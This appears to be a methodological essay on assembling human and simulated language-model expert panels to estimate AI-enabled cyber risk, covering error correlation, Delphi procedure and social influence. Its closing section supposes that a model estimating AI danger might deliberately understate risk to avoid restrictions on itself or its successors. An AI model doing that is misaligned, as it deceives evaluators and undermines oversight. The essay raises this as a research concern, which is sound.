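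The four professions gave similar answers, but on at least one question they were wrong. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so recruiting from four professions had not prevented a large error in the median forecast.

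It makes more sense to set quotas by evidence and method before considering job titles. On a panel of twelve about AI-assisted hacking, an organiser might allow at most four members whose main evidence is the developer's own report. The other seats could go to people who have run their own tests, work from records of real attacks, or start from long-run crime statistics. The source audit can supply these categories if the organiser sends candidates the form before inviting them. These numbers are a judgment call, and no study has tested them.

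The arithmetic gives firmer support to a cap per employer. Suppose nine members come from nine different employers and their errors correlate at 0.1, which makes them equivalent to 5.00 independent experts. A tenth member from a new employer raises this to 5.26. A tenth member who shares an employer with one of the nine, and whose errors correlate with that colleague's at 0.5, raises it only to 5.05. Adding a third person from that employer lowers it to 4.96. With correlations like these, one person per employer is best. A second does no harm, but a third makes a simple average less accurate.

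People who have seen unpublished test results deserve a seat even if they are somewhat less accurate than other candidates, because they can correct an error that every reader of the public documents shares. They may work for a developer, an outside evaluator or a government institute. Two members whose unpublished results come from the same laboratory may share most of their errors, so the cap on members from one employer should also apply to members who get their data from one source.

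Specialists from outside AI have evidence that does not come from AI evaluations. A police officer who investigates ransomware knows how often attackers fail and why, and a laboratory manager knows which steps novices get wrong. They may not know what current models can do, and their errors about this could be large, but those errors cannot come from an evaluation report they have never read.

Generalist forecasters contribute a method, which usually starts from how often similar events have happened. But they work largely from public documents, so their answers may be less distinctive than their reputation suggests. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters and experts largely agreed, though the superforecasters expected slightly less progress. One or two generalists on a panel of twelve would add the method, while filling half the seats with them would mostly add people who have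 read the same documents.

When the budget allows either a new member or another report for the existing members to read, adding the member is usually better. In Broomell and Budescu's model, extra judges typically improve a group faster than extra cues do.

### Two published panels

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues had 272 members from 37 countries. Of the 211 who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America, two were in Africa, and three were in Latin America and the Caribbean. Of the 227 who gave a type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. Because so few worked at these companies, most members probably relied on public evidence about the newest models, although some at other organisations may have had private access.

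The entry rules narrowed the range of evidence further. Members needed either at least two years in a relevant AI role, such as governance or safety research, or at least three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk. An epidemiologist or fraud investigator without such a record would not have qualified.

Saeri and colleagues recruited through invitations, peer nominations, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Invitations and peer nominations reached 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. About 109 other members appear to have come through the form or the networks, and nobody can calculate a response rate for those routes. Peer nominations also tend to bring in people who already talk to one another. At least fifteen of the named contributors outside the core team list an affiliation with MIT, where the study was organised, and five belong to a single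 Oxford research group.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel aimed to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. It launched with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues found many of them through citation counts, leading conferences and well-known institutions, and let invitees recommend others. They also compared respondents with invitees, which few panels do. Ties to Effective Altruism, a philosophical and social movement with a strong interest in AI risk, were twice as common among respondents (28%) as among invitees (14%). Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

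The definition of a tie was deliberately broad, covering anyone whose work focused on AI safety or whose employer had received funding linked to the movement. When Murphy and colleagues reduced these members' weight to match the invitation list, the overall results hardly changed. This is good evidence that the imbalance did not shift the averages on those questions, but it does not show whether members with and without such ties had read the same things. Reweighting also roughly doubled the influence of each laboratory employee, and therefore of whatever those employees had in common.

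Of the 119 policy specialists, 75 worked for just 17 organisations. In a panel this large, that concentration has a small effect on the average correlation between members' errors. If those 75 were spread evenly, only about 2% of all pairs of policy specialists would share an employer. Even if errors correlated at 0.5 within an organisation and 0.1 elsewhere, the average correlation would be about 0.11. The main limit on a panel of this size is the correlation between people at different organisations, which a list of employers doesn't show.

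Neither panel has published which documents each member relied on, who had seen unpublished results, or who had discussed the questions with whom. But both collected written reasons, so an analyst could count how often experts cite the same few reports. This count would be an easy first measure of shared information.

The two panels are less separate than their different methods suggest. RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supplied members to the Longitudinal panel and also appear among the affiliations in the Delphi study. Readers who treat the two results as independent confirmation are probably counting some of the same influences twice.

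### Conflicts of interest and independence of error

Official bodies' rules for selecting experts mainly concern competence, conflicts of interest and balance. Under Article 68 of the EU's AI Act, members of the scientific panel that advises on general-purpose models must have up-to-date expertise in AI and be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. The European Commission chooses them and must ensure fair gender and geographical representation. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 people who serve in a personal capacity and disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The International AI Safety Report has a chair, Yoshua Bengio, who leads the writing team, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations.

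These bodies write assessments and advice rather than average numbers, so the formula for the effective number applies to them only loosely. Still, their rules show what officials mean by independence. The EU's rule excludes people with a stake in the answer. The UN's limit of two per affiliation comes closest to addressing correlated errors, and it happens to match the cap in the nine-employer example. None of the three sets a quota based on the evidence candidates rely on.

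Having no conflicts of interest is different from making independent errors, and a rule that secures one can damage the other. Two professors with no ties to any developer may still make almost identical errors if both rely on the same system card. Employees of two rival laboratories have obvious conflicts, but each may know test results that the other has never seen. Excluding both employees removes a likely source of bias, but it also removes some of the people best placed to notice what the public documents leave out.

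Suppose an employee's answers are 15 points too low on average, with a random error of 15 points unrelated to the other members' errors. The employee then has the same expected squared error as the outsider with twice the usual variance, and adding either one to a panel of twelve unbiased members improves the panel's average equally. The employee's bias lowers the mean by only 1.2 points. If six of the thirteen members had this bias, the mean would fall by 6.9 points.

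This calculation assumes that the employee is honestly mistaken. Someone who wants a particular result can exaggerate their estimate to shift the average, and a regulator also has to consider public trust. One solution is to invite people with a stake in the answer as witnesses, who present evidence and answer questions but give no estimate. The panel gets their private information without their biased estimates, although all the members then share the witnesses' errors.

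Saeri and colleagues report that the core team declared no competing interests, but acknowledge that some panel members might hold positions in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only totals limited the influence of such interests. Anonymity may well discourage members from answering to please an employer, but it cannot change beliefs they acquired by working there.

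### When few people know both fields

All this advice assumes that the organiser has candidates to choose from. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a 2026 workshop with 22 experts thought specialists in fields such as cybersecurity gave the most valid estimates but were scarce. The participants thought specialists who also understood AI development were even scarcer, but necessary for meaningful estimates. If they are right, an organiser who turns away a fourth such person because of an employer cap may be making a mistake.

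The objection has some force, but scarcity also makes duplication more likely, because organisers invite the same few people each time. Four of the workshop paper's eleven authors are also named as contributors to the Delphi study. Suppose an organiser finds three people who know both fields, and their errors correlate at 0.5. Their average is as accurate as that of 1.5 independent experts. Adding an outsider with twice the error variance and uncorrelated errors raises that figure to 2.0 with equal weights. The outsider would make the average less accurate only if their error variance were more than about 4.7 times the others', which means a typical error more than about twice as large.

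A newcomer's error could well be that large on a narrow technical question. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. In forecasts of the laboratory trial of novices, however, the superforecasters' median was much closer to the result than the virologists', though this was a single question.

If the organiser splits the question into the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the resulting harm, the panel needs fewer people who know about all three. Criminologists can estimate the attempts and insurers the harm without knowing how language models work. People who know both crime and language models can then concentrate on the steps where they must judge how a model's ability affects the chance of success. Even if only four such people are available, the organiser can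 still seek four different sources of evidence.

But splitting the question does not make its parts independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If people who overrate the model make both estimates, and each is 20% too high, the product is 44% too high. The organiser should therefore avoid giving every AI-dependent step to specialists who rely on the same evaluation. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread among specialists in other fields, which would ease the shortage. But if these outsiders all learned about AI from the same few reports, they would lose some of their advantage.

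## Running the panel without adding dependence

Experts who have little in common before a session can make much the same errors after it. The malware workshop run by Murray and colleagues is useful to follow from start to finish because they published the experts' answers from before and after each discussion. The same group changed several of the steps in its larger exercise on ransomware in December 2025.

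### The briefing pack

The workshop's experts all received the same file on each hacking task. Cybench had files for only some tasks, so the organisers wrote a new set with help from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of the benchmark's creators reviewed it. The organisers ranked the tasks by how long the fastest human team had taken, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. Some experts objected that a task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than hard. If they were right, the ranking could have led everyone to overrate the same models.

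A pack has to standardise the question, which is different from standardising the evidence. During the workshop, experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task once or every time. Several answered on different assumptions. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray and colleagues settle the last point by defining "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. A shared definition like this removes random error without adding shared evidence. But they also give experts as much background as possible, including base rates, incident reports and similar past cases, which makes each expert better informed but also means they all start from the same records.

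One alternative is to give subgroups different evidence. Suppose four reports have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If everyone reads all four and weighs them equally, everyone gives the same answer, so the panel's spread is zero even though the answer's error has a standard deviation of 10 points. If four equal subgroups read one report each, the panel's mean is just as accurate, but the subgroups' answers differ as much as the reports do. The usual standard error, calculated from the four subgroup answers, is then about 20/√4, or 10 points, which matches the standard deviation of the mean's error.

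Splitting the reports also guards against members giving one report too much weight. If everyone read all four but gave one of them 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the standard deviation of the error would rise to 14.4 points. Splitting cannot correct a mistake that all four reports contain, and a member with one report cannot check it against the others until the discussion. The argument for this procedure is based on arithmetic, and the procedure still needs a trial on a real risk panel.

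### The baseline figure

Every expert started from the same baseline of 25% for criminals without a model. People often adjust too little from a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. After discussing the easiest task, all seven experts whose answers appear in the published table put the probability between 25.5% and 30%. Those small increases may be right, since several experts wrote that such a model would add little. But the organisers did not try the question with another baseline, so nobody knows how much a different one would have changed the answers.

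If each expert takes the given baseline and adds an estimate of the model's effect, any error in the baseline enters every answer in full, even if the experts are immune to anchoring. Suppose the baseline's error and each expert's own error about the effect are independent and all have a standard deviation of 10 points. The errors in the experts' answers then have a correlation of 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5, and seven experts are worth 1.75 independent ones.

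For the December exercise, the modellers built their baselines from incident data and case studies. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, one expert reviewed each baseline model in full, and the modellers usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. A single reviewer's mistake could therefore reach the whole panel.

Some evidence suggests that experts do not simply accept every figure they are given. Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with their supporting reasons. The reviewer challenged all three. This is encouraging, but it comes from one person whose job was to look for faults. A panel member who receives a baseline as the starting point for another question has less reason to challenge it.

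It seems better to ask members for their own baseline before showing them the official one. The organiser can then tell whether they disagree about the level of crime without AI or about AI's effect on it. In the December exercise, one expert gave a figure for crime with AI that was only a third of the baseline without it. The modellers suspected that the expert had ignored the baseline, but the expert might also have thought it far too high. Asking for the expert's own baseline would have shown which. This step, too, is an inference from how errors spread, and no trial has tested it.

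### The first estimate

Private estimates should come first because early opinions can sway later ones. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which the first few opinions lock a group into a wrong choice. The workshop's experts estimated individually for seven and a half minutes before each discussion. But they worked through five tasks in turn, after a brief warm-up discussion, so only their estimates for the first task came before they had discussed any of the tasks.

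The table gives each group's mean answer in percent, with the lowest and highest answers in brackets. Group A had four experts for the first two tasks and three afterwards, and Group B had three and then two.

| Hardest task the model can solve (fastest human time) | Group A, first | Group A, revised | Group B, first | Group B, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.0 (27–35) | 28.3 (28–29) | 41.8 (25–75) | 27.0 (25.5–30) |
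| 42 minutes | 43.0 (35–55) | 41.5 (35–45) | 27.4 (25.1–30) | 27.7 (27–28) |
| 123 minutes | 40.0 (30–50) | 39.0 (32–45) | 30.0 (30–30) | 30.0 (30–30) |
| 244 minutes | 51.7 (40–60) | 58.3 (55–60) | 33.5 (32–35) | 33.0 (33–33) |
| 330 minutes | 70.0 (65–75) | 71.7 (70–75) | 37.5 (37–38) | 38.0 (38–38) |

By the last task, the groups' estimates were 32.5 points apart before discussion, and discussion barely changed the gap. Each group had settled on its own argument. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard tasks would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that these exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware development is messy. One member of Group B wrote beside their "first" estimate for the last task that, based on the discussion, they should give more weight to whether the challenge resembled a real network.

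The groups contained different people and may have differed from the start, so the table cannot show how much of the gap came from talking. It does show that a private estimate is not independent if the panel has already discussed a similar question. The December exercise avoided this problem because its nine experts, out of 43 invited, worked through every first-round question separately and in their own time before meeting.

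Panel members also see the questions in the same order. Some participants in the workshop felt pushed to raise their answer with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. An organiser could give half the panel the reverse order, which would push the two halves in different directions, and then compare their answers to get a rough measure of the effect. We can't tell from the workshop's results how large the effect was.

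Each first estimate also needs a note of the evidence behind it. The workshop asked for short reasons, and Group A's members gave them for 16 of their 17 first estimates, while Group B's members did so for only 3 of 12. Group B's members agreed more closely, but readers have much less information for judging why. The form should ask which document or experience moved the expert away from the baseline. The organiser should not open the discussion, or reveal answers entered in a shared spreadsheet, until every member has filled in the form.

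### When people see one another's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw their group's average on two questions, everybody's answers on another two, and nothing on the remaining two.

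When students saw other people's answers, the spread of their answers shrank a great deal, but the error of the group's combined answer changed only slightly. The truth also tended to lie closer to the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues scored a group 6 if the truth lay between its two middle answers and 0 if it lay outside the range of all twelve, and seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point. The students also grew more confident.

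The small improvement was partly luck. The groups' typical first answer (the geometric mean, which a few huge guesses affect less) was too low on all six questions. Those guesses put the ordinary average far above the typical answer, so showing people the average pulled their answers up towards the truth.

The result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. A group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, so if the spread shrinks and the group's error doesn't change, the members' average error must have fallen. Becker (2018), a dissertation on social influence, cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data that confirmed this, and argues that the experiment was too small to detect a gain for the group. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports the same kind of individual gain. People in groups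 of six guessed a proportion three times, seeing the others' answers between guesses. The median individual error, on a 0 to 100 scale, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8. Nearly all the gain came with the first revision, which is a fair argument for stopping after one revision.

Whether the group itself improves may depend on who can see whose answers. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of contacts; a centralised network, where a few people had far more influence than the rest; or a control group, where people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Group estimates became more accurate in the decentralised networks, but were as likely to get worse as better in the centralised ones.

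Their explanation uses a simple model in which each person's new answer is a weighted average of their own old answer and the mean answer of the other people they can see. In an invented example, the truth is 10%, one expert says 10% and two say 40%, so the mean is 30%. If all three see one another and give their own answers half the weight, the answers move closer together but the mean stays at 30%. If the accurate expert instead gives their own answer 80% of the weight and the other two give theirs 40%, the mean falls to 26%.

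Suppose everyone keeps half the weight on their own answer, but one expert is at the centre and the other two see only that person's answer. The mean falls to 25% if the accurate expert is at the centre and rises to 32.5% if one of the others is.

The gain in a decentralised network therefore depends on accurate people being harder to sway. Becker cites research in which confidence and accuracy were correlated, but it is uncertain whether this holds for questions of AI risk. In the December exercise, the modellers checked whether experts further from the group's mean also gave wider ranges. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. Some dissenters were evidently confident, though it is not yet known whether they were right.

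The problem also affects professionals. In *Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Adjodah, Leng and colleagues (2020) collected 4,634 pairs of price forecasts from 2,037 people who worked in finance. Each pair had one forecast made before seeing a chart of other people's forecasts and one made after. Sets of forecasts that relied more on other people's were less accurate on average, but their accuracy varied less from round to round. In the round that ended with the Brexit vote, relying on others improved accuracy. Adjodah and colleagues inferred reliance from a model rather than assigning it at random, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the two experiments.

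These results conflict less than they appear to. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the Zurich findings with a simple model and concluded that whether influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start. An organiser does not know how accurate the panel is, so the safest choice is to keep influence even by showing every member every answer, without names. Becker describes a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed noticeably less when they exchanged answers anonymously than when they could see one another. The facilitator should ask questions but give no number, because everybody listens to the facilitator. I inferred this last rule from the network results, and none of these experiments tested a facilitator.

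### What groups leave unsaid

Exchanging reasons works better than exchanging only numbers. In the invented case of the flawed evaluation report, suppose one of the ten experts has spotted the scoring mistake and answers 10%, while the other nine repeat the report's 40%. The mean is 37%. If the one expert explains the flaw and the others accept it, the mean becomes 10%, the correct figure. Averaging the original answers can't produce this result because it gives the only informed member a tenth of the weight.

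However, groups are bad at bringing out such knowledge. Stasser and Titus showed in 1985 that groups tend to discuss what all their members already know. Researchers study this with a "hidden profile", a problem that a group can solve only by pooling what its members know separately. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates. Candidate A has six merits and three faults, and Candidate B has three merits and six faults. All three judges know A's three faults and B's three merits. A's six merits and B's six faults are divided among them, so each judge knows only two of each. Each judge therefore sees two merits and three faults in A, and the reverse in B. All three prefer B, the worse candidate, and their agreement seems to confirm the choice.

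Chance explains part of the difficulty. Suppose each member of a five-person panel independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all five know has an 83% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. Adding members who have read the same documents raises the chance that shared facts come up, but not the chance that the private one does.

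*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it. Larger groups talked longer, and more of their discussion, proportionally, covered information they already had in common. In another hidden-profile experiment, where groups had to identify a suspect, *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Enhances Information Sharing and Group Decision Making Quality* found that groups made better decisions when they exchanged more of what only one member knew. This is a correlation, and better groups may simply both exchange more of this information and make better decisions.

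The obvious remedy is to have members begin by sharing what only they know. The facilitator can use the source audit to decide whom to call on, and can check the notes beside the first estimates to see who used evidence that nobody else mentioned. A member bound by confidentiality might still be able to say which published figure they distrust. The hidden-profile studies are stronger evidence for the problem than for this remedy, since they do not test speaking order.

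### Is discussion worth the risk?

Discussion makes the panel look more precise even if nobody learns anything. If five experts' errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate at 0.3, the true standard error of their mean is 9.9 points, but the usual calculation from the spread gives about 5.6. If everyone then moves halfway to the group's mean without hearing new evidence, the mean and its true standard error stay the same, but the usual calculation now gives 2.8.

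The error correlation has risen to 0.70 and the effective number of experts has fallen from 2.3 to 1.3, but the panel's average is no worse than before. The effective number fell because each expert has learned from the others and is now more accurate alone, so averaging the panel improves less on any one expert. Sharing does harm when a reader mistakes the narrow spread for independent agreement, or when the group follows someone influential who is wrong.

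The possible gain from discussion is larger than this suggests. An organiser who forbids discussion gives up the chance to expose and remove the error that all five experts share. Removing it would reduce the true standard error to 5.6 points.

Discussion can also catch misread questions, but not reliably. In Group B, one expert first answered 75% for the easiest task, when the other two had answered about 25%, then said 30% five minutes later. The expert had most likely misread the question at first. But two other participants also misread it, and the organisers confirmed this only after the workshop, when they had to discard both sets of answers. Asking every member to restate the question in their own words before the first estimate would probably catch more of these errors without revealing anyone's estimate to the others.

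Few of the experiments test discussions in which people give reasons, as they do on a risk panel. Becker describes one from 1973, by Gustafson and colleagues, in which small groups gave better estimates after talking than people who worked alone. The groups had answered more than once, so practice may explain the difference. On balance, a panel whose members hold different evidence should talk. If the audit shows that all the members have read the same two reports, a discussion will mostly repeat those reports, so the organiser could collect written corrections to the question instead.

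### The revision

Workshop participants had two and a half minutes to make their second estimate. The range of answers narrowed in nine of the ten group discussions, and in the tenth the two members had agreed from the start. There was no control group that answered twice without discussion, so nobody can say how much of the narrowing came from the discussion and how much from people reconsidering on their own.

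The organiser should ask for a reason whenever a member changes an estimate, as one revision shows. On the 244-minute task, a member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%. The other two had first answered 55% and 60%, and the one who said 60% had written that the task looked very impressive "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage". The member who moved may have heard a good argument or may have deferred to the majority. The published reasons accompany the first estimates, so we can't tell which. A line beginning "I changed my answer because" would have helped, and members who couldn't complete it might decide to keep their original answer.

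The organiser should keep both rounds of answers and the reasons for each change. Murray and colleagues combine only the second estimates, which is reasonable if the discussion brought out new evidence but risky if it brought out only the majority's opinion. With these records, an analyst can check which happened and can still combine the first answers instead.

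## Using AI models as panel members

A careful panel takes weeks, and few people are qualified to sit on one, so some organisers have begun asking language models to answer as if they were experts. Each model receives a persona, a short description of the specialist it should imitate. *Scalable Delphi* estimates that a conventional three-round Delphi takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Its rerun of the malware workshop with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69. An organiser can also reword a question or add a new report and ask again the same afternoon.

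The shortage of people who know both AI and the field at risk matters as much as cost. According to Jackson and colleagues, workshop participants wanted to know whether models could ease it. Some doubted the idea because it is new and has little supporting evidence.

### How a simulated panel works

*Scalable Delphi* keeps the structure of a Delphi but fills every role with a language model. Its cybersecurity panel has five personas: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. All five run on the same model and read the same evidence. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. A model acting as mediator then summarises the figures and arguments without attributing them. The personas revise their estimates, and the organiser takes the mean or median.

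Nobody knows the true probability of most attacks, so the paper tested the method on AI agents' known scores on hacking benchmarks. The panel saw the descriptions and scores of all but one agent, then estimated the missing score. Across three benchmarks, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents' scores. Memory does not seem to explain this accuracy, because the models' errors were roughly three to four times as large when they had to recall scores on one of the benchmarks without seeing any other results.

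This is good evidence that a model can judge how one AI system compares with others, but weaker evidence that it can estimate danger, because a benchmark doesn't include criminals or defenders. The tests also used only one round of estimates, so they cannot show whether the mediator and the revision improve anything.

One question about ransom payments suggests that a mediator's feedback can make estimates worse. The briefing sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to ask what that average would be now that criminals use AI. On both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, four of the five personas instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. On the Opus panel, only one persona read the question as intended. After the mediator told the panel that one expert was notably higher than the rest, that persona cut its estimate from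 $575,000 to $275,000. Its counterpart on GPT-5.1 did not lower its estimate. The human experts had read the question as intended, and rewording it removed the misreading on both models.

The simulated panels also resembled the human ones in the malware workshop. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. This is a lenient test, however, because the two human groups were 16.6 points apart.

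### Nine people and five personas

The December 2025 cyber-risk study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compared nine human experts with five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one ransomware scenario. Both panels estimated the same quantities. The experts answered in two rounds, but the personas answered in only one because a second round had made little difference in early trials. Following the prompt, each persona went through the steps of the benchmark task, made a first estimate, assessed the uncertainty around it and gave a final answer.

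The personas' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%. Because the risk model multiplies these factors, the humans' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk could be more than ten times the personas'.

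There is no known answer against which to check the human or the model estimates. *Scalable Delphi* put the same scenario to other models and found that whether their estimates were higher or lower than people's depended on the model. For an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark task, the median human estimate was 30 criminal groups, compared with 27 from GPT-5.1's panel and 175 from Opus 4.1's. An organiser who had run only one of these models would have concluded either that models agree with people or that they give far higher estimates.

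The personas also disagreed with one another less than the people did. According to the study, this could be real agreement or a lack of variety among the personas. The difference matters because the study used human estimates of AI's effect for only one of its nine risk scenarios. In two of the scenarios, the personas' figures implied that attacks do less damage with current AI than with no AI. This was partly because the personas gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average. A human reviewer checked all the model-generated values for plausibility, but this pattern is hard to spot by looking at one number at a time.

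### Are ten personas ten experts?

The simplest way to form a panel from AI models is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that the answers are independent draws from that model's own distribution of answers. More draws show more precisely what the model tends to say. If the model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a single answer has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority of 11 answers has a 75% chance, and the majority of 101 has a 98% chance. Averaging repeated numerical estimates likewise does not reduce the model's systematic error.

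None of these studies reports an error correlation for repeated answers from one model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the nearest measurement, for copies of one model trained with only the random seed changed. The copies' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Answers from separately trained copies should differ more than repeated answers from a single copy, so the correlation for repeated answers is probably higher.

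Personas add only a little variety. In the ransomware scenario, *Scalable Delphi* found that first estimates from different personas on the same model were 2.4 points apart on average, while those from the same persona on different models were 4.8 points apart. After the mediated round, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. In the paper's rerun of the malware workshop, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" moved the panel's estimates by only 2 or 3 points.

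These gaps give a rough estimate of how strongly the personas' errors correlate. If the differences are about normally distributed, a gap twice as wide means four times the variance, so three quarters of that larger variance comes from the choice of model and a quarter from the persona and chance. The errors of two personas on one model would then correlate at 0.75 or more, because mistakes that both models make don't show up in the gaps and would raise the correlation. Ten personas would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent ones. After the mediated round, the correlation is about 0.99, which makes the ten equivalent to about one.

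These figures come from two models and one set of questions, and nobody has yet checked them against known answers. A simulated panel may still be accurate, since its average is about as good as one answer from the model, which was quite good for benchmark scores. But it would be a mistake to divide the spread of the ten answers by √10 and report the result as a margin of error.

### Models from different developers

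A panel that replaces personas with models from several companies can still have correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

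The rate of shared wrong answers cannot be converted directly into ρ, and some wrong options appeal to everybody. Later studies measured the correlation itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Changing the prompt's wording or the output's randomness made almost no difference to the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Pairs of models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators contained about twice as many independent votes as the panel of models.

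*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used questions closer to those of a risk panel. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors correlated at 0.77. This correlation overstates the problem for a panel that estimates frequencies, because the errors, like those of the economic forecasters, partly reflect chance in how each event turned out.

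The newest measurements come from Hossain and colleagues (September 2026), who had models choose the better of two answers, first on a general test and then on a safety test.

| Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | Relation between two sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro (Spiro) | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
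| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Better answer, general / safety | 0.56 / 0.60 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | Same | 0.42 / 0.32 | 1.6 / 1.8 |
| Five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | Same | 0.20 / 0.29 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| Those six frontier models plus the five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | Same | 0.19 / 0.25 | 3.8 / 3.1 |

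The three leading models from different companies were at least as correlated as three from Google alone. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, and each model independently made mistakes on another 4% of questions, the models' errors would appear to correlate at about 0.46, because accurate models would all be marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. We could then learn little about the models from the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key barely changed the result for the small models, but those models make so many errors of their own that mistakes in the key matter less.

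Mixing strong and weak models gives the highest effective number, since the errors of a frontier model and a small one had a correlation of only 0.07 on the general test. But the formula assumes equal accuracy, and the small models were right 66% of the time while the three leading ones were right 92% of the time. A majority vote of those three was right 93.3% of the time on the general test, slightly more often than the mixed panel at 91.5%. On the safety test, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

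Work on more practical tasks gives similar results. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that sorted software packages by whether they were relevant to cryptography were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared forecasts of how new ventures would fare. Of the groups of models or people it tested, only one pair of models beat the best single model, and the margin was not statistically significant. But organisers can rely on the best model only if they know in advance which one it is.

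None of these tasks is an AI risk estimate, so the correlations are only a guide to the likely range. ρ is much easier to estimate for models than for people, because models can readily answer 400 calibration questions. But the correct answers must be newer than the models' training data. Spiro judged that the outcomes of 27% of the forecasting questions were probably already in that data.

### The circularity objection

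When a panel of language models estimates the danger of language models, the estimators are the same kind of system as the thing they assess, a problem Jackson and colleagues call "epistemic circularity". An honest model may have a blind spot about what such systems can do, which would affect the assessment of every similar system. As models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their estimates could also become strategically biased. For instance, a model might give a low figure to avoid restrictions on itself or its successors.

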